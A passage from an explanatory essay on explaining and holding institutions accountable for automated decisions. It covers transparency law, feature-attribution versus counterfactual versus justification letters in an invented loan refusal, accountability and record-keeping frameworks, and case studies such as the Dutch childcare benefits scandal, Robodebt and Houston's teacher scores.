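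### Duties in other laws

Other laws require different kinds of information, and some of them are not yet fully in effect.

| Law | What the affected person can get | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | The procedure and principles actually applied in an automated decision | In force |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | The AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision | Unclear before December 2027 |
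| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | The specific principal reasons for refusing credit | In force |
| California's rules on automated decisions | How the system used the person's data, and how the business used the output | Main duties start on 1 January 2027 |
| Public bodies' duty to give reasons | Reasons for the decision itself | In force, but varies by country and type of decision |

The GDPR entry may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments that would make it easier to use automated decisions for contracts. They would also let organisations refuse access requests from people who abuse the right for purposes other than protecting their data. A lender might argue that a refused applicant who wants evidence for a dispute is abusing the right in this way. The proposal is separate from the law that changed the AI Act in July 2026, and does not appear to have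 been adopted by October.

Article 86 of the AI Act is broader than the GDPR in one respect. It also covers decisions that a person makes on the basis of a high-risk system's output, so a bank could not avoid it by having an employee take the final decision. It applies only where no other EU law already provides the right. Its starting date is unclear. The Act's general date of application was 2 August 2026, and Article 86 is outside the chapter that contains the postponed duties on high-risk systems. However, that chapter also contains the rules that define a high-risk system, so a deployer could argue that nobody can rely on Article 86 until those rules apply. The meaning of "main element" of a decision is also unclear. If it includes the standard the deployer applied, Article 86 will come closer to requiring a justification than Article 15 of the GDPR does.

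In the United States, a lender that refuses an applicant credit must send reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires the reasons to be specific, so the lender cannot merely say that the applicant failed to reach the required score. The official commentary adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered. But the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so the law requires almost no justification, and a notice may simply list "length of residence".

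In 2022 and 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued guidance that lenders cannot use the complexity of their models to excuse a vague notice. The bureau has since become less active, and in May 2025 it withdrew 67 guidance documents. The Act and Regulation B impose the duty to give specific reasons, so that duty does not depend on guidance.

California's rules cover businesses that use software to replace, or substantially replace, human judgement in important decisions such as hiring and housing. People will be able to ask about the system's logic and the part its output played in the decision. But the rules protect trade secrets without the case-by-case weighing that the Court of Justice requires, and California's privacy law exempts personal data covered by the federal law on financial privacy, which excludes much ordinary bank lending.

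Public bodies often have to go further, because their decisions need a basis in law. English law has no general duty to give reasons, but statutes and the courts' rules on fairness impose one in many situations, including housing benefit. According to Vredenburgh, English lawyers say this duty shows others how the body is likely to decide in future and lets the affected person see whether there are grounds for an appeal. In the United States, the Supreme Court held in *SEC v. Chenery* (1943) that a court may uphold an agency's order only on the grounds the agency itself relied on. A public body therefore has to give its actual reasons, and those reasons have to be good in law. An attribution list for a risk score would rarely contain either the body's actual reasons or legally good ones.

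### One refusal, three letters

The bank, applicant and figures in this example are invented. Owen Tansley asks Halden Bank for a £6,000 loan to buy a van. The bank's model estimates a 24% chance that he will default, and the bank refuses anyone above 15%. His credit file shows two missed payments on a phone account, but the account belongs to the previous tenant of his flat.

The first letter uses a feature attribution:

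> We have declined your application. We estimated a 24% chance that you would not repay, compared with an average of 8%. Two missed payments added 7 percentage points, your existing debts added 6, and having lived at your address for only four months added 5. All other information took off 2.

Tansley can contest the missed payments, since he has never had that phone account. He can also object that people who rent often have to move, so a recent move shouldn't count against him. But he can't tell whether removing the missed payments would get him the loan. Even if he knew about the 15% limit, he might subtract 7 from 24, get 17% and give up. His score without the missed payments would actually be 14%, because the 7 points are only an average effect and missed payments count for more in this model when the applicant also has large debts.

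The second letter uses counterfactuals:

> We have declined your application. We would have approved it if your credit file had shown no missed payments, or if you had asked for £3,500 or less.

Tansley learns from this that the phone account is worth disputing, because correcting it would change the result. He can also use it to plan, if he can find a van for £3,500. But he does not learn that his recent move counted against him, so he has no reason to object to that.

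The third letter justifies the decision:

> We have declined your application. We don't lend to anyone with an estimated chance of default above 15%, because we would lose money on such loans at our current interest rates. Your file shows two missed payments in the past year, and your existing repayments take up 42% of your income. About a quarter of our past borrowers in that position did not repay. We disregard missed payments on a disputed bill. If yours were on such a bill, or if our information is wrong, you can send us evidence and a lending officer will look at your application again.

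Tansley can now contest the facts, claim an exception or ask why the bank compares him with that group of borrowers. He could also complain to a regulator that the limit is too strict. But the officer wrote this letter from the bank's lending policy, which does not mention how long applicants have lived at their address, so this letter also leaves out the recent move.

| What Tansley might argue | Attribution | Counterfactual | Justification |
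|---|---|---|---|
| The missed payments are not mine | Yes, but he can't tell if it matters | Yes, and he knows it would change the result | Yes |
| A recent move should not count | Yes | No | No |
| You overlooked an exception in your policy | No | No | Yes |
| Your limit is too strict | No | No | Yes |

Each letter is accurate but incomplete. The counterfactual is the most useful to this applicant because the problem is an error in his file. Someone with a correct file who objects to the bank's policy would learn more from the justification. The bank could serve both people by adding two sentences to the third letter, explaining that the applicant would have got the loan without the missed payments and that the model also counted the time at his address.

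### What affected people say they need

Researchers have mostly tested such letters by asking people whether a decision seems fair. An early paper, *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018), reports three studies of invented decisions about matters such as loans and insurance. Participants saw explanations in four styles: a feature attribution, a counterfactual, a similar past case, or statistics about people in the same groups. The style made little difference to how just a decision seemed when each person saw only one. Differences appeared when the same person saw several styles, and decisions explained by a similar case seemed least just. In interviews, people objected to being judged by generalisations about others, and some found the whole process undignified, whatever the explanation.

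More recent work finds larger effects. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) summarises a study in which people considered decisions fairer if they received clear, individual reasons. The reasons also narrowed the gap in perceived fairness between automated and human decisions. The review also warns that explanations can overload people with information.

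An affected person is unlikely to see four styles of explanation side by side, so the results Binns and colleagues got when participants saw only one style are closer to real conditions. But participants in both lines of research were mostly rating decisions about somebody else or about an imagined version of themselves, and a person who has just lost a benefit may respond quite differently to a letter explaining the decision.

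Schmude and colleagues (2025), in *Information that matters*, studied what people want to know before they see any explanation. They interviewed people without expertise in AI about two systems, one that predicts jobseekers' chances of employment and one that monitors health, and let them ask the researchers questions. Participants who thought a system was risky asked about the intentions behind it, while those who saw little risk asked how it worked. After receiving answers, participants felt more confident but had trouble judging how much they had understood.

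This gap between confidence and understanding makes perceived fairness a poor test of a letter. *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness* (2026) proposes that people judge fairness mainly by their own picture of how a system works, which is often incomplete or wrong. This is still a hypothesis, but if it is right, a letter could make an unfair system seem fair by giving people a more agreeable picture of it.

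A better test of an explanation is whether it helps people spot wrong decisions. Data Protection Report describes a research note on explaining AI in credit decisions from the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's financial regulator. Participants who received more information about how the algorithm worked showed worse judgement on average. This supports the Court of Justice's view that sending people the formula doesn't help them, and suggests that even simplified accounts of a model can distract people from an error in their own file.

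### Would justifications serve people better?

Kolářová and Schmude (2026), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, argue that explainable AI has concentrated on the wrong kind of information. In their view, affected people care less about how a model weighs its inputs than about whether the institution is entitled to use it in this way. By justifications they mean the norms and values behind a system's use. They claim that justifications answer questions affected people have, help them decide whether to accept or contest a decision and by what route, and make developers and institutions think about accountability from the start, since somebody will have to defend each choice.

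They illustrate the idea with a system that Austria's public employment service planned to use to rate jobseekers' prospects. One information sheet sets out arguments on both sides of whether misclassification could harm people. Another lists the ethical principles that the institution said had guided the system, and could be paired with a further sheet on whether the system follows them in practice. They think a justification should present several points of view, invite opposition and suit the relationship between the institution and the reader.

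Wasserman Rozen and colleagues are much more sceptical about explanations for affected people. They identify four reasons why the law requires decision-makers to give reasons: doing so improves the decision, supports due process, acknowledges the autonomy of the people involved, and strengthens the decision-maker's authority. The first function depends on the decision-maker's psychology. A judge who has to write down her reasons works more slowly, worries about her reputation and may change her mind when she cannot defend her first thought. These pressures do not affect a model, and a post hoc explanation comes too late to change its output.

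They argue that explanations of models also serve due process badly, because lay people cannot understand them and the organisation has an interest in keeping them vague. They doubt that a machine can acknowledge anybody's autonomy. They think explanations work too well at the fourth function, getting people to accept decisions, and cite research in which people complied more readily with a computer's request when it came with an empty justification. An explanation that only makes people accept a decision may leave them worse off than no explanation.

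The argument about psychology is persuasive when software writes the letter and nobody reads it before it goes out, but weaker when a person is responsible for the decision. A caseworker who has to write "your earnings have gone up" still has to look at the payslips. Having to give reasons can also affect the people who build a system. If Halden Bank had to use every refusal letter to defend counting a recent move, its managers might ask for a model that ignores recent moves. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues mention such effects on designers but expect them to be small, and they offer no evidence either way.

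Their warning applies to justifications as well, perhaps more strongly. Kolářová and Schmude see it as an advantage that people accept unfavourable decisions more easily when they agree with an institution's goals. They cite a project in which a local community helped choose the priorities of an algorithm that distributed donated food, which made people more willing to accept results that went against them. That acceptance was reasonable because the participants had helped to set the rules. A benefit office that merely prints its values on a letter could gain the same acceptance without giving people any say in the rules. Kolářová and Schmude admit that justifications without factual explanations can satisfy readers while hiding discrimination, so they want people to receive both.

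They also insist that institutions have the main responsibility for checking a system, since individual complaints cannot fix systemic faults. Little is known yet about how well the letters work. Kolářová and Schmude list as open questions which information most helps people contest a decision and how to measure whether contesting has succeeded. An organisation could test its letters by sending different versions at random and having independent reviewers re-examine a sample of all cases, including those in which nobody complained. The better letter would lead more people with wrong decisions to challenge them, without encouraging hopeless challenges from others.

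## Who answers for the procedure, and on what record

A clear refusal letter may show Owen Tansley that Halden Bank made a mistake, but it won't get him a loan if the bank can ignore his complaint. A council can also publish everything about its risk model and change nothing when a reader finds a fault. An institution answers for its decisions only if someone has the power to question it and act on a bad answer, and has records to check the answer against.

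### The parts of an accountability relationship

Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is the official or organisation whose conduct is in question. The forum is whoever the actor answers to, such as a court, a parliament, an audit office or a superior. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

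The consequences can be informal. For Bovens, they include fines, bad publicity and demands for a minister's resignation. A body other than the forum may impose the consequences. For example, an ombudsman usually can't force an agency to act, but can report to parliament, which can put pressure on the minister. Bovens requires only that consequences be possible, because otherwise the actor is merely providing information.

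Suppose Eastmere Council puts a 40-page description of its risk model on its website. The council has explained its conduct, and perhaps justified it. But nobody has to read the document, and the council doesn't have to answer questions about it and faces no consequences if a reader finds a fault. If an audit office had to examine the document every year, could question the head of benefits and could make the council suspend the model, the document would become part of an accountability relationship.

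The Dutch government's Algorithm Register is an example of publication without a forum. Its entry for the system that calculates childcare benefit for about 700,000 households gives the system's purpose and an email address for questions. A journalist or member of parliament could start from this entry, but publishing it does not make anyone ask questions or act on the answers.

In March 2025, the US State Department announced that it would use an AI tool to search foreign students' social media for support for terrorist groups, and revoke visas on that basis. Pamuk's *Beyond Transparency* cites news reports of 1,400 revocations in the first month and a half. The government did not show the students any evidence against them or explain what part the tool had played.

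### Accountability as the basic aim

In *Explanation < Justification*, Gillis and Simons (2019) argue that accountability should be the basic aim of rules on automated decisions, with explanation and transparency as means to it. Accountability requires an institution to justify its choices, and the kind of explanation this requires depends on who is justifying what to whom.

Gillis and Simons imagine a driver who wakes up paralysed after a wheel came off her car. An accurate report by her bed describes the forces on the wheel and the molecules of the crash barrier, but she wants to know why the wheel came off when Ford had serviced the car a month earlier. They think that explaining a model's calculations to an affected person often misses the point in the same way.

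An explanation can help a company avoid harder questions. For example, a hypothetical tool could let Facebook users change their recorded sex, location or interests and see how their News Feed changes. Users might feel that Facebook had explained itself, even though it had not said why it ranks posts by engagement.

Gillis and Simons argue that institutions should justify the choices behind their decision procedures to well-funded regulators. A regulator would ask about the procedure's goals, the company policies that shape it, and how staff and software work together. It would also ask how the company chose the outcome to predict, the training data and the inputs, and would expect reasons for every answer. Individuals would find this kind of questioning difficult, because many struggle with even simple disclosures and see only their own case.

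Gillis and Simons also value accountability for its own sake. A king might govern well because he fears a revolt, but he owes his subjects no account of his decisions. Citizens of a democracy are entitled to such an account, and Gillis and Simons hold that companies whose rules shape public life owe one too.

They are persuasive about what institutions should justify, but less so when they play down individuals. No regulator is likely to look into Joan Pryor's £20.80 a week, so she needs a forum that will. A regulator may also fail to act. Pamuk also worries that technical disclosure gives power to the experts who can interpret it, many of whom work for private companies and answer to nobody. She wants institutions to justify whole systems to the public in terms it can understand and by standards set through politics.

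Pamuk objects to counterfactual explanations for a similar reason. Suppose a child protection agency told parents that their risk score would fall if they moved to a new home or had mental health treatment. The parents would learn of a way to keep their child, but the state would have more power over how they live, and they could not question why those changes matter. Giving reasons would help, but the parents would also need someone who could overrule the agency.

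Different forums can take on different questions, but they all need records to do so. At Eastmere, the appeal body could judge Pryor's award, an auditor could judge the model, and elected councillors could judge whether the council should be looking only for overpayments.

### What a reviewable procedure records

A procedure is reviewable if it leaves records that let people check each step later. Cobbe and colleagues take the idea from English administrative law. A court that reviews a public body's decision asks whether the process was proper, for example whether the official considered everything relevant and nothing irrelevant. It does not usually ask whether the official made the best decision. The court can often tell whether the process was proper from the inputs and the case file, without understanding how a model works internally.

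Cobbe and colleagues want records to be relevant to the people who will use them, accurate and complete, proportionate to what those people need to know, and easy for them to understand. They do not want organisations to record everything. A mistake could go unnoticed in a million lines of computer logs, just as it could if a file were missing.

When an organisation commissions a system, it should record what the system is for, why it is needed, what risks it identified and what it did about them. It should also keep its supplier contracts, which should give it the right to inspect what it buys. If Eastmere's minutes showed that the council chose to predict only reductions because managers wanted to save £400,000 a year, it could not tell an auditor that its only aim had been to pay everyone correctly.

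Developers should document their choices while building the model, as Selbst and Barocas propose. The record should also cover where the data came from, how the developers filled gaps in it, how they tested the model and how they defined success. Cobbe and colleagues give the example of an American tool for predicting reoffending. Its developers called it fair because Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate. Its critics called it unfair because, among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were more than twice as likely as white defendants to have a medium or high score. The tool could not satisfy both definitions of fairness, so its developers had to choose, and a reviewer needs to know that they made this choice.

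For each decision, the organisation should record the inputs, the output, the model version, what the screen showed, what the person did and what happened afterwards. Pryor's file contains almost all of this, but it lacks a line such as "claimant says shifts end next week".

Finally, the organisation should record its audits, what they found, what it changed as a result, and what it disclosed to whom. A good audit depends on the earlier records. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether Eastmere's model overstates the risk for private tenants, and looks at claims that scored between 60% and 65%. Like DWP, Eastmere enters code 2 for forms that never came back as well as for reductions. These invented figures show the problem:

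| Claims scoring 60–65% | Private tenants | Other tenants |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 200 | 200 |
| Caseworker found a reduction | 90 | 116 |
| Form never came back | 34 | 8 |
| Total recorded as code 2 | 124 (62%) | 124 (62%) |

If the auditor has only the codes, the model appears to be accurate and to treat both groups alike. With a separate code for missing forms, the auditor would see that caseworkers confirmed a reduction for 45% of the private tenants and 58% of the others. Some people who never replied may also have had a change to report, so the true gap could be smaller. But the model learned from the same codes, so it may have given private tenants high scores partly because they return fewer forms.

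Cobbe and colleagues propose a framework but did not test whether organisations that follow it make better decisions. They also admit that records are of little use unless someone has the power to act on them.

### Proving consistency without publishing the rule

Some organisations have good reasons to keep a rule secret. If a tax authority published the signs it looks for in a tax return, people who cheat could avoid them. In *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2016) propose ways for an organisation to prove that it applied the same rule to everyone without making the rule public. They call this consistency procedural regularity, and it also requires the organisation to fix the rule before it knows whose cases will come up.

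Their main tool is a cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. Eastmere could use one as follows:

1. On 1 April, the council saves its model and the 60% threshold in a file, *r*. Software generates a secret key, *k*, and calculates a short string, *c* = C(*r*, *k*). The council publishes *c* in a newspaper.
2. Nobody can work out the rule from *c*. Nor can the council feasibly find a different file and key that produce the same string.
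3. The council makes similar commitments to the inputs and score for each claim.
4. If Pryor appeals, the council gives the appeal body the files and keys. The appeal body repeats the calculation and checks that it gets *c*. If the council had quietly lowered the threshold to 50% in June, the strings would not match. The appeal body can also run the model on Pryor's inputs and check that it returns 71%.

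The council could still lose the key or commit to a meaningless file. This would look bad, but nobody would find out what rule it had used. A zero-knowledge proof can close this gap by proving mathematically that a secret has a certain property without revealing the secret. For example, a seller could prove that she had paid the right tax on a sale without revealing the price. Eastmere could use one to prove that the committed model and inputs gave a score of 71% while keeping both private.

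Kroll and colleagues also consider decisions that involve chance, such as the US lottery for diversity visas. If Eastmere reviewed some claims at random, a dishonest official could use a computer to repeat the draw, thousands of times in minutes, until it picked a claimant he disliked. The random numbers therefore have to come from a source outside the control of anyone with an interest in the result.

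The techniques have to be part of the design from the start, and complete verification of software is expensive. Kroll and colleagues also point out that consistency does not make a rule lawful or sensible. Eastmere could prove that it treated every private tenant in the same unreasonable way. A proof about the model mainly addresses the suspicion that somebody changed the rule or singled a person out. It would not reveal that Pryor's earnings figure was 19 months old or that a caseworker had failed to ask a question.

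### The Dutch childcare benefits model

The Dutch tax authority used a machine learning model from April 2013 to July 2020 to find childcare benefit applications with a high risk of error or fraud. NL Times' *People with low incomes under extra scrutiny at Tax Service* (2021) reports that the authority admitted low incomes had raised the risk score since at least March 2016. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), which draws on official Dutch documents, adds that the model gave higher risk scores to applicants who were not Dutch citizens.

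A civil servant had to review each high-risk application by hand, but Amnesty International found that the reviewer received no information about why the score was high. The reviewer could not tell whether a doubtful document or the parent's nationality had raised the score. The model also adjusted itself over time, so an auditor would have needed the exact version that scored each application.

The authority stopped the benefits of selected parents and asked them for more evidence, but often refused to say what was missing. It also had to recover enough money to pay for its anti-fraud work, which gave it a reason to keep finding fraud. Parents could face demands for large sums because of a missing signature or a late payment of their share of the childcare costs. *System failure in the digital welfare state* (Bouwmeester, 2023) reports that the authority wrongly treated an estimated 26,000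 people as deliberate fraudsters.

Transparency, justification, oversight and consequences all failed in this case. If the reviewers had seen that nationality raised a score, some might have objected. But an explanation of the score would not have protected a parent who had forgotten a signature, because the harsh repayments came from the authority's reading of the law. Amnesty International does not claim that the model caused all the harm.

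Parents could go to court, but the judges accepted that reading for years. DutchNews.nl's *Highest Dutch court accused of 'discrimination' after childcare benefits scandal* (2021) reports that the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, had upheld judgements against them. It changed course in October 2019. These parents had a forum that could question and overrule the authority, but it failed them because it applied the wrong standard.

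Larger consequences came late. The Dutch government resigned in January 2021, and that December the data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for unlawfully using nationality data. A fine on a public body comes out of public money, so it probably affects officials less than a threat to their own positions. The dispute over such models has continued, and in May 2026 NL Times reported that a commission had urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination.

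### Australia's Robodebt

Robodebt, which ran from 2015 to 2019, did not use machine learning, and its central calculation was simple. The government took a person's yearly income from tax records, divided it by 26, and used the result as evidence of what they had earned in each fortnight.

A hypothetical student earns nothing for the first 13 fortnights of the year and claims benefits, then works for the other 13 at A$2,000 a fortnight. Her yearly income is A$26,000, so averaging gives A$1,000 for every fortnight, including those in which she earned nothing. If her benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar of earnings above A$400, the software calculates an overpayment of A$300 a fortnight, or A$3,900 in total. She was entitled to all of that A$3,900, but to prove it she may have to find payslips that are several years old.

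The law based entitlement on what people had earned in each fortnight, so the average alone could not prove a debt. A royal commission reported in 2023 that government lawyers had raised this problem in 2014, before the scheme began. From March 2017, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal ruled in several cases that averaging did not prove a debt. An appeal could have led to a published ruling, but the department did not appeal and continued to use averages for everyone else.

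The scheme ended after Deanna Amato challenged her debt in the Federal Court, where the government conceded in November 2019 that the debt was unlawful. When the court approved a settlement for other victims in 2021, it found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people.

Robodebt failed mainly on justification. A faithful explanation of the calculation would have been easy to write but would not have made the calculation lawful. The scheme could also have passed a test of procedural regularity, since a computer can divide everybody's income by 26 in exactly the same way. Transparency failed because the public could not see the legal advice. Oversight failed because the scheme removed much of the checking that staff used to do before the government claimed a debt. A successful appeal had too narrow a consequence, since it cancelled one person's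 debt and left the method in place.

The case supports Gillis and Simons's argument that institutions must justify their choices, not just describe their calculations. It is also evidence against relying on regulators alone, since the government conceded only after one affected person brought a claim.

### Houston's teacher scores

The school district in Houston, Texas, rated teachers with EVAAS, a statistical model that compares the test progress of a teacher's pupils with progress across the state. A teacher could lose her job because of a low score. SAS, the company that sells the model, treated its formulas and software as trade secrets, so teachers could not check their scores.

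The Houston teachers' union sued the school district, and in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017) a federal court let the teachers go to trial on their claim that the district's use of scores to evaluate them denied them a fair procedure. The court noted that the district did not verify the scores. The district also would not correct an individual score, because changing one could alter the rest.

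The main failure was a lack of transparency, which also made oversight impossible. A teacher who suspects that the model has credited her with another class's results needs to see the data and the method. A typical explanation of the output, such as "Your score would have been average if your pupils had gained four more points", would not be enough, even if true. SAS could have used a zero-knowledge proof to show that it had treated all teachers alike, but this would not have exposed a mistake in the class lists.

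The court rejected the argument that the scores were too inaccurate to use, because the US Constitution requires only a rational connection between such a policy and its aim, and even a crude measure can have one. It therefore left largely unanswered whether the scores were good evidence of teaching.

Unlike the Dutch parents, the teachers found a forum that took their side in time to change the policy. Later in 2017, the district agreed in a settlement not to dismiss teachers because of scores the teachers could not verify.

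### Official schemes for assigning explanations

*Explaining decisions made with AI* (2020), by the ICO and the Alan Turing Institute, sets out six types of explanation. The table applies them to Eastmere and suggests who needs each one most.

| Type | What it covers | Example at Eastmere |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale | The reasons for a decision | Pryor: her earnings and the 65p rule |
| Responsibility | Who runs the system and whom to contact | Pryor: how to reach the Benefits Review Team |
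| Data | The data behind the model and the decision | Caseworker: the age of the earnings figure |
| Fairness | Steps taken against bias | Auditor: results for each type of tenancy |
| Safety and performance | Accuracy, reliability and security | Managers: how many flagged awards were wrong |
| Impact | Effects on individuals and society | Councillors: hardship caused by repayments |

The ICO's distinction between process and outcome applies to all six types of explanation. For fairness, an explanation of the process would describe how developers tested the model for bias, and an explanation of the outcome would tell Pryor whether the council treated her like similar claimants. An organisation chooses which types to put first based on the setting and the possible harm. Leslie similarly advises public bodies to take less trouble over a spam filter than over software that looks for cancer in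 blood samples.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, binds federal departments. Before using a system, a department must fill in a questionnaire that places the system on one of four levels, according to how serious and lasting its effects could be. The department must publish the result, and its duties increase with the level. At the lowest level, it can explain common decisions on a web page. At the two highest levels, it must send an explanation with each refusal, and a person must make the final decision. Since a 2023 revision, explanations have had to include a justification of the decision with the main factors behind it.

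The British scheme is better at matching information to readers, while the Canadian one is better at making a department think before it starts. The British scheme is guidance, so ignoring it has consequences only if an organisation also breaks the law. Canadian departments answer the questionnaire about their own systems, and may be tempted to choose answers that lead to a lower level.

Either scheme might have failed to stop Robodebt. Canada requires departments to consult their lawyers early in a project, but Australian officials had legal advice and went ahead anyway. They might have behaved differently if they had needed approval from someone outside the department who had read that advice.

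### The costs of disclosure and record-keeping

Trade secrets are often the first objection to disclosure. Cobbe and colleagues mention an Australian who asked how an automated system had calculated a rental subsidy and could not get an answer because another company owned the system. Public bodies can avoid this by refusing to buy systems they are not allowed to inspect or explain. The Houston court similarly concluded that if a secret formula makes a fair procedure impossible, the company can keep its secret, but the agency has to stop using the formula for such decisions.

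Without such terms, outsiders depend on an agency's goodwill. Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, asked dozens of cities for access to their risk-scoring systems. Only Rotterdam handed over its model, source code and training data, and that took months of negotiation.

Gaming is a danger for only some inputs. Kroll and colleagues point out that people have most reason to manipulate a proxy that is easy to change. If Eastmere announced that low savings reduce a score, some claimants might under-report their savings. But if it announced that an old earnings figure raises the score, claimants could avoid a review by sending in a new figure, which is what the council wants. An organisation that fears gaming should therefore say which inputs it is worried about, and could show those to an auditor in private.

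Good records also take staff time. If Eastmere reviews 10,000 claims a year and a useful note takes four minutes to write, the notes take 667 hours, or about 18 weeks of one full-time employee's work. This may be reasonable when a mistake can cost someone £20 a week, but the council should not spend the same time on decisions it can easily reverse. Detailed files also create a privacy risk, because they collect sensitive facts about people in one place.

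Staff may write records only to satisfy auditors. If managers check only that every file has a note about future earnings, a caseworker can paste "asked claimant, no change expected" into all of them without asking anyone. A false note is worse than none, because it could persuade an appeal body that somebody had asked Pryor about her shifts when nobody had. An auditor can test for this by phoning a sample of claimants and asking what the caseworker said to them.

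Publication can become a formality too. In *Use of AI in Government* (March 2025), the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee criticised British departments for publishing only 33 records about their algorithms by January 2025. That figure doesn't show whether anyone uses the records. To measure use, an auditor could count the appeals, audits and parliamentary questions that cite a published explanation, and check how many led to a change. If 9,000 people opened Eastmere's 40-page description and nobody cited it in a challenge, the council would have reason to ask whether it had published the wrong information or whether its readers had nowhere to take their objections.
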